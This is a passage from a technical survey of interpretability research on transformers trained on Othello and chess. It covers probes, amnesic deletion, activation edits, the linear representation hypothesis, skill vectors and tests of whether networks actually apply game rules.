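In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted properties from the activations of BERT, a transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides, to test directly whether the model used them. They trained a linear classifier to find a property, projected the activations so that this classifier no longer worked, trained another, and repeated this until no linear classifier could do better than always guessing the most common answer. Then they measured how well BERT predicted words from what was left.

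Linear probes could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy and the end with 83%. Deleting this information from the last layer did not hurt word prediction, which went from 94.0% accuracy to 94.2% without phrase starts and 94.3% without phrase ends. Deleting detailed parts of speech, which a probe could read with 89.5% accuracy, cut word prediction from 94.1% to 12.3%. Across the six properties tested, how well a probe could read a property had essentially no correlation with how much its removal hurt word prediction.

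A deletion can also do damage simply because it is large. Removing the parts of speech took out 585 directions, so Elazar and colleagues also removed 585 random directions. Accuracy then fell to 56.5%, so much of the damage, though not all of it, came from the size of the edit. They also gave the network the correct parts of speech again after the part-of-speech deletion and retrained the output stage, and accuracy recovered to 92.7%. Removing grammatical relations between words took out 738 directions, and supplying those relations again restored accuracy only to 73.8%, so that deletion must have destroyed something else too. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) reproduces the overall pattern and argues for methods that delete less by accident.

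BERT may make some use of phrase boundaries. In the test above, the word it had to predict was included in its input. When the word was hidden, as in BERT's training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points and removing information about phrase ends lowered it by 1.5, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. The effect is small, but it suggests that a network may use a piece of information in some situations and not in others.

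### What an intervention proves and how it can mislead

The Othello edit is a more specific test than a deletion because it should make the network switch to a particular new set of legal moves, and the network produces nearly all of them.

*Large language models learn to represent the world* raises an objection that its author could not refute. The legal moves in a position reveal a good deal about the board, so the probe may be reconstructing the board from a list of legal moves inside the network. If so, the edit would only replace one list of legal moves with another, and the resulting change in predictions would be unsurprising.

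Two facts count against this objection. First, with two empty squares left, a list of legal moves has at most two entries, which cannot determine the colours of 62 discs. If the probe had to guess most colours late in the game, its average error would probably be well above 1.7%. Second, when Li and colleagues edited only the deepest layers, the board that the probe read changed, but the network had too little computation left to adapt its predictions. If the activations had held only a list of legal moves, a late edit should have worked at least as well as an early one. The critic who raised the objection later called the experiment good evidence that even small transformers can build internal models.

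Another problem is that an edit can push the activations to values they never take in normal use. In the hand-built switch network, the residual stream still contains the number of flips $c$ after the MLP has run, but the output doesn't use it. Suppose we add another layer with a single neuron that computes $\max(0,c-8)$ and pushes the answer towards "on". With eight choices, $c$ is never more than 8, so the neuron outputs zero on all 256 histories. A researcher who sets $c$ to 12 activates the neuron, sees the answer change from "off" to "on", and wrongly concludes that the network uses the number of flips on real inputs.

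The same doubt applies to the Golden Gate Bridge experiment, which held a direction at ten times its normal maximum. Beckmann and Queloz draw on philosophical work in which a representation must affect the output and the network must also use it in a way that explains its success at the task. A dormant path like the extra neuron fails the second condition because it contributes to no correct answer.

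Gradient descent on a probe does not guarantee that the edited activations are normal, and for unreachable boards no normal activations exist for comparison. The best reply is that the network predicts almost exactly the right legal moves on 2,000 edited boards. A dormant path could easily disturb the predictions, but it would have to contain the rules of Othello to produce such specific results. For reachable boards, a cleaner test is to copy the activations from a real game that leads to $B'$, since the network does produce those values.

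An edit may also change unintended squares. Li and colleagues added a penalty for this to the loss, but it did not clearly help. In one set of runs, the average error was 0.22 without the penalty and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it. The low error on predicted moves shows that any side effects rarely changed which moves were legal, but discs that affect no legal move could have flipped unnoticed.

A failed edit is not conclusive either. Editing the disc on C4 at only one layer might have left the output unchanged just because the next layer restored the disc.

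The experiment is good evidence that the later layers use something close to the board state the probe reads. It does not show how the earlier layers compute that state, which may involve many local rules, or whether all of the network's predictions fit one consistent board.

### Seven architectures and a game of checkers

Other researchers have since trained seven language models of different designs and sizes on Othello, and with enough games the models predicted the next move well. The main new measurement was "unsupervised grounding", which uses a method from translation. The words of two languages form clouds of points with similar shapes, so a program can often match English words to French ones without a dictionary. Applied to Othello, the method matches what a model has learned about the squares to positions on a board, without any labelled pairs. In some settings, up to 99% of the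 matches were correct.

This shows the models had learned the layout of the board, such as which squares are neighbours. Li and colleagues had already seen signs of that layout when they plotted the weights of their 64 probes as points and found a shape like a cloth draped over a ball. The layout doesn't include which squares are black at a given moment, and neither measurement involves an edit. The seven models therefore add more to the evidence about what networks learn from lists of moves than to the evidence about what they use.

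*CheckersGPT* (Joshi, Sharma and Modi, 2024) studied checkers with less helpful input. Its networks read game records one character at a time, so even a square's name is spread over several tokens. After training on 22,607 human games, an eight-layer network produced sequences in which 99% of moves were legal. Linear probes with the "mine or yours" labels read the 32 playable squares clearly better from trained networks than from untrained ones, and in the eight-layer network they did better at deeper layers.

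By contrast, a network trained on 16 million random games rarely produced a valid game, yet probes could read the board from it about as well as from the other network. It seems to encode a state that it doesn't use, though the scoring may exaggerate the failure, because a single wrong character makes a whole game invalid. A 400-character record holds about 50 moves, and a network that got 95% of its moves right would complete a valid game of that length only about once in 13 attempts. Joshi and colleagues call their probe results a weak signal and made no interventions, so it remains unknown whether either network uses the board it encodes.

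## Linear, nonlinear and relative encodings of state

The first probes to read the board from Othello-GPT needed a hidden layer, because linear probes had failed. This left open whether the network stored the discs' colours in a form that no weighted sum can read, or stored something simpler that the probe's hidden layer converted into colours. Neel Nanda showed that it stored something simpler by relabelling the discs as "mine" and "yours". His result also made Othello-GPT a standard example in a wider argument about how networks encode facts.

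An encoding is linear if a fact corresponds to a direction in activation space, so that a weighted sum of the activations recovers it. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks generally encode facts this way. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) traces the current wording to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, and links the idea's appeal to word vectors from 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". Such results were less reliable than they seemed. One well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

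The survey also uses Smith's (2024) distinction between strong and weak versions of the hypothesis. The strong version is that every feature a network uses is a linear direction, so one counterexample refutes it. The weak version is only that some features are linear directions, and it is hard to see what would refute that.

### Why the form matters

Everything in the residual stream got there by addition. If $u_1,\dots,u_n$ are the contributions of the token embedding, the attention heads and the MLPs so far, then for any probe direction $w$

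$$w\cdot h=w\cdot u_1+w\cdot u_2+\dots+w\cdot u_n$$

A researcher who has found $w$ can therefore see how much each component contributed to the reading. This doesn't work for a nonlinear read-out. If the read-out is the product of two weighted sums, for instance, the effect of one head's contribution depends on what all the other components contribute.

Editing becomes simple too. Adding $\alpha w$ to the stream changes the reading by $\alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$ and leaves the readings along perpendicular directions alone.

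### Mine and yours in place of black and white

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) probed the Othello-GPT that Li and colleagues had trained on random games. They kept the probes linear but changed the labels, so that a disc counts as "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and as "yours" otherwise. A disc that stays black therefore changes its label after every move.

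With colour labels, linear probes reached at most 75.0% accuracy on this network, and two-layer probes reached 98.7%. With the relative labels, linear probes reached 99.6%, and were already at 90.9% in the earliest layer tested.

Nanda and colleagues report 34% to 37% accuracy for a linear probe on an untrained network. That baseline seems unfairly low, since always answering "empty" is right about half the time. A better baseline is to give the most common answer for each square at each move, which scores 61.8%. Both baselines are far below 99.6%.

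### Why colour defeats a linear probe

For a disc on some square, let $r=+1$ if it is mine and $r=-1$ if it is yours. Let $s=+1$ when Black is about to move and $s=-1$ when White is. If $c=+1$ stands for a black disc and $c=-1$ for a white one, then

$$c=r\,s$$

The disc on E4 starts out white. (Row 1 is at the bottom of the board here, as in the opening moves given earlier, but standard Othello notation puts it at the top.) In one game, Black opens at E3, which turns E4 black, and White answers at D3. In another, Black opens at D6, White answers at C4, and E4 stays white through both moves.

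| Moves so far | To move | Disc on E4 | $r$ | $s$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E3 | White | black, yours | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| E3, D3 | Black | black, mine | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| D6 | White | white, mine | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| D6, C4 | Black | white, yours | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Suppose the activations hold $r$ and $s$ but not their product. A linear probe for colour then computes a score $ar+bs+d$ and should answer "black" when the score is positive. The two rows with a black disc require

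$$-a-b+d>0,\qquad a+b+d>0$$

and adding these gives $d>0$. The two rows with a white disc require

$$a-b+d<0,\qquad -a+b+d<0$$

and adding these gives $d<0$. No choice of weights satisfies all four. A threshold could still get three rows right, but if the four cases are equally common, the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the probe gives each colour a probability of one half. Over a 60-move game, an average of about 30 of the 64 squares are empty, or 47%. A probe that recognises every empty square and guesses every colour would therefore be right on about 47% + 26.5% = 73.5% of squares, which is close to what the linear probes achieved.

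A hidden layer removes the obstacle, because

$$rs=\max(0,r+s)+\max(0,-r-s)-1$$

needs only two hidden units. This is probably close to what the two-layer probes had learned. It also means that they were partly computing the colours themselves, which was Mitchell's original worry. They were computing them from a board that the network had already worked out, though, and not from a list of moves.

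The relative code suits the task because the legal moves stay the same if every disc changes colour and the turn passes to the other player. Relative labels let the later layers use one set of rules, whereas with colour labels they would need two, or would have to combine each colour with the turn before applying any rule.

### Editing the board with one vector

To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer:

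$$x'\leftarrow x+\alpha\,p_{\text{mine}}$$

They used the same scoring as Li and colleagues, on 1,000 test positions, and also tried erasing discs by adding the "empty" direction.

| Average errors against the edited board | Changing a disc's owner | Erasing a disc |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.72 | 2.73 |
| Gradient descent on a two-layer probe | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Adding one vector | 0.10 | 0.02 |

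This only matches the earlier result for changed discs, but it is better evidence. Gradient descent can move the activations in any direction that satisfies the probe, while vector addition can only move them by an adjustable amount along a direction fixed in advance, and it still produces the right legal moves. As with the earlier method, editing too few layers fails.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tests whether the network keeps a second linear copy of the board. Probes after layer 5 were right 99.4% of the time. After each square's two probe directions were removed, retrained probes were right 33% of the time, and the paper treats this as proof that the representation is unique. The 33% figure is odd, since a probe that always answers "empty" should do better unless the test balanced the three possible answers. The experiment also can't rule out a nonlinear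 copy.

### Empty squares and flipped discs

The moves alone show which squares are still empty, so attention can collect this information in the first layer. Nanda and colleagues checked this in the weights by multiplying each move's embedding by the matrices of a first-layer attention head, which gives the vector the head writes when it attends to that move. This vector should point away from the probe's "empty" direction for the same square. Over the 60 playable squares, the average cosine similarity was −0.862, where −1 would mean exactly opposite. Accuracy at telling empty squares from filled ones also rose from 76.8% before the first attention step to 98.9% immediately after it.

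Some attention heads attend only to the current player's own moves and others only to the opponent's, so each head switches between odd and even positions from one turn to the next. This fits a network that encodes the state as "mine" and "yours" throughout.

Another direction marks the discs that the latest move flipped. Linear probes found these with an F1 score (a measure that penalises both missed and false detections) of up to 97%. Subtracting the "flipped" direction for a disc that had just flipped reduced the average error, measured against the board without that flip, from 1.69 to 0.49. So the network uses this direction, although the edit is less clean than the others. A person would track the board by applying such flips one move at a time, but an eight-layer transformer can't do that for a 60-move game. Nanda and colleagues treat the "flipped" direction as a clue to a computation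 they had not yet explained.

### Days on a circle

Some features, such as the day of the week, do not fit on a line, because a line would put Monday and Sunday at opposite ends even though Monday follows Sunday. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. They used sparse autoencoders, which learn to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and then grouped similar directions together. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, they found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in order around circles.

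If day number $\alpha$ sits at the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

then adding $\beta$ days is a rotation by $2\pi\beta/7$, and the week wraps round by itself. Engels and colleagues gave models questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. They then moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle to its average value. In early layers this shifted the answer almost as much as copying the whole layer from a run with the other day. GPT-2 has the circles too but got only 8 of 49 right, about what guessing would give, so a circle alone doesn't make a model able to calculate with it.

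Whether the circular encoding of the days of the week counts against the linear representation hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis is worded. Two weighted sums of the activations give a day's coordinates. The seven days form a heptagon, and a straight line can separate any one corner from the other six, so a linear probe can identify the day. Engels and colleagues therefore call the circles linear but not one-dimensional, while Lee, Canby and colleagues list them as counterexamples.

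Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute that the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" moves the activation towards Sunday and "very late" moves it towards Tuesday, as if the circle measured time. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gupta and colleagues found that these shifts were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and that phrases like "very rainy" caused similar shifts. When a prompt asked for an hour, pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push off the circle, along the direction that separates early from late, changed it by one to two hours. The model seems to represent the days as seven separate states arranged in a circle.

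Feucht and colleagues (2026) found that a model can arrange cyclic concepts in a circle without using the circle to calculate. This weakens the general case that circles are a unit of computation, but the edits by Engels and colleagues are still evidence for this in the tasks and layers they tested.

### Facts stored by size

A clearer counterexample comes from recurrent networks, which read tokens one at a time and carry all their information forward in a single list of numbers. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained such networks to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. The smallest networks represented each token with a vector that had the same direction at every position, and encoded the position in the vector's size.

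A one-dimensional example shows why linear probes fail on such a code. Let each token be $+1$ or $-1$, and store two of them as $h=t_1+0.1\,t_2$. The four possible sequences give $-1.1$, $-0.9$, $0.9$ and $1.1$. The sign of $h$ is the first token, so a linear probe can read it. The second token alternates $-1$, $+1$, $-1$, $+1$ as $h$ increases, so no single threshold separates its two values. But once the network has output the first token, it can subtract $t_1$ from $h$, and the sign of the remainder is the second token. Csordás and colleagues call these "onion" representations because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

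They trained edits based on three different hypotheses about the code and measured how often each edit changed the repeated sequence as intended.

| Size of the memory | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate directions for each position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Separate directions for each pair of neighbours | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
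| Position stored as size | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Lack of space is a plausible cause. Separate directions for thirty tokens at each of nine positions would require 270 directions, while the small networks have only 48 or 64 numbers to store the sequence in. The bottom row shows that the size-based edit also works on the largest networks, even though they have separate directions for each position. A successful edit therefore shows that a description of the code is good enough to control the output, but another description may work equally well.

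*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes two often conflated claims: that the activation is a sum of feature directions, and that a weighted sum can recover each feature. In the one-number example, the first claim is true but the second is false. How much of this applies to transformers is unclear, since Csordás and colleagues did not test them. Such a code also suits reading a list in order but would be poor for looking up one square of a board.

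### The hypothesis in 2025 and 2026

Few researchers now defend the strong version. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate many features well. The paper also gives two reasons to expect linear codes. Networks consist largely of matrix multiplications, which handle directions easily, and transformers repeatedly rescale their activations, which favours codes that don't depend on the activations' size.

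However, allowing nonlinear codes can produce false positives. A common way to show that a network implements an algorithm is to match parts of its activations to the algorithm's variables and check that edits to one behave like edits to the other. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the matching function can be arbitrarily complicated. In experiments, they got a perfect match between randomly initialised language models and an algorithm for a grammatical task that those models couldn't do. So interventions protect against false positives only when the researcher also limits the complexity of the matching function. Allowing only linear functions is one option, but it would miss the onion codes.

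Some of the remaining disagreement is about which claim is being made. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. For example, multiplying all activations by an invertible matrix doesn't change what linear probes can decode, but it can make perpendicular feature directions no longer perpendicular.

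Even a successful set of linear probes can miss structure. The Othello probes use 192 separate directions, three for each of 64 squares, as if "E4 is mine" had nothing to do with "E5 is mine". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, replaced them with one vector $r_s$ for each square and one vector $f_c$ for each label, and scored each combination as

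$$\ell_{s,c}=r_s^{\top}\,M(h)\,f_c$$

where $M$ is a learned linear map that turns the activation into a matrix. With 52 numbers for each square and two for each label, this probe reached 99% accuracy with 57.5% of the parameters. They could also recover the ordinary probe directions from it. For any given square and label the score is still a weighted sum of the activations, so the board remains linearly encoded. The 192 directions simply have a common plan.

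### A fact about the network or about the labels

Nanda and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical network that predicts gravitational forces, in which one neuron stores the square of the distance between two bodies. A researcher who probes for distance will call the encoding nonlinear, and one who probes for squared distance, the quantity in Newton's law, will call it linear. "Linear" thus describes a relation between a network and a set of labels. Lee, Canby and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the feature and the dataset. When these are fixed, whether a weighted sum of activations recovers the labels is a fact about the network.

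The freedom to choose labels can still produce misleading results. In a space of 512 dimensions, a linear probe can typically fit any two-way labelling of up to 513 activations perfectly, so a fit on a small sample is not evidence that the network encodes those labels. Testing the probe on new games solves this problem, but someone could still try a hundred labellings and present the one that worked as the network's own representation of the board.

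The best check on a choice of labels is whether they predict something that played no part in choosing them. The relative labels do well on this test. The symmetry of Othello's rules also gives a reason for using them that anyone could have written down before training a probe. Nanda found them without trying out different labels, when he noticed a neuron that responded to one pattern of colours on odd moves and to the same pattern with the colours swapped on even moves. For worlds where no such symmetry suggests the labels, a researcher could choose them using one trained network, test them on another trained from a different random start, and report how many labellings failed.

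## Board, legal moves and player skill in chess models

Chess pieces move between squares, whereas an Othello disc stays on its square and only changes colour. A network that follows a chess game therefore has to determine which of twelve kinds of piece, if any, is on each square.

The arrangement of pieces on the board doesn't always determine which moves are legal. A player may castle, which moves the king and a rook in one turn, only if neither piece has moved. A pawn may capture another pawn "en passant" only on the turn right after that pawn advanced two squares. Two games can reach the same arrangement of pieces and allow different moves, so the game state has to include a few facts about earlier moves.

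Chess also has huge archives of games between real players of very unequal strength, so a network can predict moves better if it models the players as well as the board. The usual notation makes the task harder. "Nf3" says that a knight moves to f3 but omits its starting square, and a network that reads one character at a time has to combine two characters just to identify the destination.

### Legal moves as a test of board tracking

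In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained 12-layer transformers on a notation that gives each move as a starting square and a destination, such as f1b5, with one token per square. This let them test board tracking without a probe, by giving the network a game so far, adding a starting square for the next move, and checking which destination it predicted.

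For example, given the moves e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 followed by the token f1, the network must predict where the bishop on f1 will go. The legal answers are e2, d3, c4, b5 and a6. If the network predicts g1, it has probably failed to track which piece is on f1, since bishops don't move sideways. If it predicts g2, it has probably failed to track the pawn there.

The test used 1,000 positions from deep in games whose move sequences did not occur in training. In one version, the starting square held the piece the player moved next. In the other, it held a random different piece that had a legal move.

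| Training games | Legal destination, piece really moved | Legal destination, another piece |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 74.0% | 65.5% |
| 50,000 | 92.9% | 85.8% |
| 200,000 | 97.7% | 91.9% |

More training data reduced some kinds of error more than others. For the "another piece" prompts, increasing the training set from 15,000 to 200,000 games cut moves that were impossible for the type of piece from 173 to 4. Moves through a blocking piece fell from 90 to 26, and moves that left the player's own king in check fell only from 80 to 49. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that the network may be mimicking the rules about blocked paths and check from its training games instead of learning a general procedure. As a milder explanation, they note that kings made up 33% of the "another piece" prompts but only 13% of the real next moves, and that some of these prompts required moves no sensible player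 would make.

### Reading the board and the players

In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) looked for a representation of the board in the activations of chess models. Nanda and colleagues had got poor results from the Othello network trained on human games, and Karvonen suspected that it had seen too few games. He trained two transformers only to predict the next character in 16 million human games from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many games as in the human Othello dataset. The transformers had 8 and 16 layers, with 25 and 50 million parameters respectively.

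The smaller network made legal moves 99.6% of the time and the larger one 99.8%. They scored 46% and 64% against the chess program Stockfish at its weakest setting, with draws counted as half a win. In a sample of 100 games, every game had diverged from all those in the training data by the tenth turn, so the networks were not replaying games they had memorised.

Karvonen then trained linear probes to classify each square as empty or as one of the twelve kinds of piece, using the "mine or yours" labels that had worked for Othello. Another probe classified the player with the white pieces as weak (below 1550) or strong (above 2050) on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength.

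| Network | Contents of a square | Weak or strong player |
|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, trained | 99.6% | 90.5% |
| 8 layers, trained | 99.1% | 88.6% |
| 16 layers, random weights | 74.7% | 69.3% |
| 8 layers, random weights | 75.0% | 70.2% |

An accuracy of 99.6% still means about one wrong square in every four boards. The probes also covered only the pieces, so they don't show whether the networks keep track of castling or en passant rights.

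### Deleting a piece

To test whether the networks use this board, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's "my pawn on c2" direction from the residual stream, leaving the written record of the game unchanged. He then sampled five moves from the edited network and checked whether they were legal on a board without the pawn. He repeated this for 5,000 positions.

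Without the edit, about 41% of moves were legal on the reduced board, mostly because the network kept outputting moves for the missing piece. The edit raised this to 92.0% for the larger network and 90.4% for the smaller one.

The edit did more than stop the network from moving that pawn, which alone could have left nearly all its moves legal. Only 85.4% of the larger network's moves after the edit were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% were legal only because the pawn was gone, such as a queen moving to the vacated square. This is good evidence that the network uses the board state, though the edit is less precise than the one in Othello. Karvonen found that deleting one pawn also made the network's representation of other pawns less distinct.

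The success of an edit also depends on the layer. In the eight-layer network, editing one middle layer produced legal moves 85.5% of the time, while editing the last layer produced them 42.5% of the time, hardly better than no edit.

### Skill as a hidden trait

The moves so far fix the board completely. They only give evidence about a player's skill, which never appears in the record and has no effect on which moves are legal. It does affect which legal move comes next. If $h$ is the game so far, $b$ the resulting position and $k$ the player's level of skill, the best prediction is

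$$P(\text{move}\mid h)=\sum_k P(\text{move}\mid b,k)\,P(k\mid h)$$

Suppose half of all players are strong and blunder on 2% of their moves, while the other half are weak and blunder on 20%. Before any moves are seen, the probability of a blunder is 11%. After one blunder, the probability that the player is weak rises to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.02), or 91%, and the probability of another blunder rises to about 18%. A network that ignored skill would predict 11% both before and after the blunder, and would have a higher loss than one that inferred skill. Training to reduce prediction loss could likewise lead a language model to infer traits of a human writer.

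The skill probe was most accurate at the last layer, while the board probes peaked about three quarters of the way through the network. Karvonen suggests that the network first computes the board state and some candidate moves, and that its estimate of skill then influences which candidate it selects.

To edit the estimate, he averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and over 2,000 games by weak players, then subtracted the weak-player average from the strong-player average. He added this "skill vector" to the activations at every character, or subtracted it from them, and had the networks play 5,000 games against Stockfish in each condition. In half the conditions, each game started from a position reached by 20 random moves.

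| Score against Stockfish | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, random start | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 8 layers, random start | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

(The unedited scores differ slightly from the earlier ones because Stockfish had a different search limit.)

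The drop after subtracting the vector is weak evidence by itself. Over 98% of the networks' moves were still legal, but almost any damage to a network would make it play worse. The gain after random openings is much harder to explain as damage. The skill probe classified 99.4% of games that began with twenty random moves as played by weak players. The unedited network therefore seems to have been predicting a bad player's moves, as it was trained to do, and the skill vector restored part of an ability it already had. This means a sequence model's ordinary output can understate what it is able to do.

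### Board features found without labels

A probe can find only what its labels describe, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions from activations alone. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied the eight-layer chess network and Othello-GPT. They trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on each, then measured how much of the board the autoencoders had found.

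The first score, coverage, is the average F1 score of the single best feature for detecting each fact about the board, such as "a white knight is on f3". The second score, reconstruction, measures how well features together recover the board in new games, using all features that correctly indicate some fact at least 95% of the time when they are active.

| Score | Autoencoder, random network | Autoencoder, trained network | Linear probe, trained network |
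|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage, chess | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Coverage, Othello | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Reconstruction, chess | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Reconstruction, Othello | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Coverage can be low while reconstruction is high because features need not correspond to single pieces. Suppose one feature is active in half the positions with a knight on f3, another is active in the other half, and neither is active in any other position. Each has an F1 score of 0.67, but together they detect the knight perfectly. Some features corresponded to patterns that square-by-square probes don't test for, such as a rook threatening a queen anywhere on the board.

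The board is thus prominent enough in the activations for autoencoders to find most of it without labels. Karvonen and colleagues still needed labels to interpret the features, and the autoencoders did worse than the linear probes, which suggests that they missed part of what the network encodes.

### Positions unlike the training games

A network that tracks human games well may still depend on patterns in human play. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, measured this dependence in networks that output the complete state after every move, including castling rights, en passant and the move counters. They trained a transformer and three recurrent designs on 10 million human games with the correct states as labels, so their results concern what networks can learn rather than what emerges from prediction.

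At the largest size, about 40 million parameters, all four designs got at least 99.95% of states in human games entirely right. Accuracy fell to between 96.6% and 99.0% on random legal games of the same lengths, and to between 61% and about 80% on random games at their full, longer lengths. The rules are the same in all three tests, so the near-perfect accuracy on human games hid errors in how the networks apply them.

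In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) gave a transformer the position itself, so it did not have to track the board. They trained it to copy Stockfish's best move on about 528 million positions, after removing positions with surplus pieces, such as three white queens. The model made legal moves in 97.2% of positions with such surplus pieces. When the back row was shuffled, as in the variant Chess960, 96.5% of its first moves were legal.

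The Chess960 figure is limited evidence that the network knows the rules, because 16 of the 20 or so legal opening moves are pawn moves that remain legal however the back row is arranged. A network could therefore do well by remembering a normal opening. Better evidence comes from complete Chess960 games, where 99.4% of the network's moves were legal, and from artificial boards with up to 15 white knights, where 90.2% were. Memorised positions could not help much on a board with 15 knights. The network chose Stockfish's preferred move only 2% of the time on these artificial boards, so its knowledge of how pieces move carried over much better than its playing skill.

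### Opponents that provoke mistakes

Average legality can hide rare failures. At 99.8% legal moves, a network that makes 75 moves in a game would play an illegal one in about 14% of games, if its errors are independent. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for such failures deliberately. They call a network sound if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence, and they had an opponent with the white pieces try to disprove this. With $h$ as the game so far and $M$ as the network's probabilities, the most effective opponent played

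$$a^*=\arg\max_{a\ \text{legal}}\ \max_{b\ \text{illegal after}\ a} M(b\mid h,a)$$

That is, it chose the legal move after which the network gave the most probability to some illegal reply.

None of the 24 trained networks was sound, so whatever rules they had learned failed in some reachable positions. This opponent forced an illegal move in at least 97% of games against every network trained on random games. An opponent that moved at random did so in 67% of games against the network trained normally on 10 million random games, and in 11% against the one trained on 16 million Lichess games. Those two rates aren't directly comparable, because a network that plays well can win before it makes an illegal move.

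Balogh and Jelasity also tried an opponent that chose moves to make a board probe as wrong as possible. If the networks relied on the board the probe decoded, this opponent should have caused many illegal moves. Against the networks trained normally on random games, it caused fewer than an opponent that played at random. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the decoded board plays no causal role in most of their networks, which seems to contradict Karvonen.

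The two results may be compatible. Balogh and Jelasity probed the last layer, where Karvonen's edits also had almost no effect, possibly because the network has finished using the board by then. Their attack is therefore good evidence against a causal role for the last layer's representation of the board, but weaker evidence about the middle layers, where Karvonen's edits worked.

### Illegal moves by general language models

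General-purpose language models are trained on text that includes writing about chess. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 by giving them a written description of a position and asking for the best move. The test used 500 positions that are common in master games, 500 reached by 20 random moves, and 500 with pieces placed at random. Every model proposed illegal moves much more often as the positions became less familiar.

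When the models did little or no reasoning before answering, their moves in the least familiar positions were on average no better than random legal moves. This comparison puts the models at some disadvantage, because an illegal move counted as a lost game and the random baseline never made one. The rise in illegal moves is the stronger finding, since the rules are the same in every position and the models did not have to reconstruct the board from a list of moves.

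Reasoning helps language models play chess. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), which had models play full games against a random opponent, models without reasoning had an instruction-following error rate of 71.9%, compared with 24.4% for models with reasoning. Those errors may include failures other than illegal moves. Pleiss and colleagues also found that reasoning improved play, but that each reasoning token brought a smaller relative gain in unfamiliar positions. The models they tested could not always apply the rules of chess to an arbitrary board, even when they knew the rules well enough to play a common opening. Their data end in March 2026, and newer models may do better.

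## Local rules versus a general algorithm

General language models may propose more illegal chess moves on unfamiliar boards because they rely on many local rules, each of which is right only in some cases. More generally, the bag-of-heuristics hypothesis holds that a network computes its answers by adding up the contributions of many local rules rather than running one short procedure that covers every case.

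For Othello, the short procedure is easy to write down. Start at the new disc and go in each of the eight directions, collecting the opponent's discs until you reach one of the player's own, then flip what you have collected. If you reach an empty square or the edge first, flip nothing. A bag of heuristics would instead give each disc a score such as

$$z=\sum_i w_i\,r_i$$

where $r_i$ is 1 if the conditions of rule $i$ hold and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is how strongly that rule pushes the disc towards "yours" and away from "mine". Some of the rules can be wrong in a given position as long as the sum comes out right.

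Local rules differ from memorisation because a rule about three squares applies to any game in which those squares match, including games the network has never seen. Together, the rules could also produce an accurate board that later layers use, in which case the probes and edits described earlier would give the same results as they would for a general algorithm. Those experiments show that Othello-GPT represents the board, but not how it computes that representation.

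### Rules inside Othello-GPT

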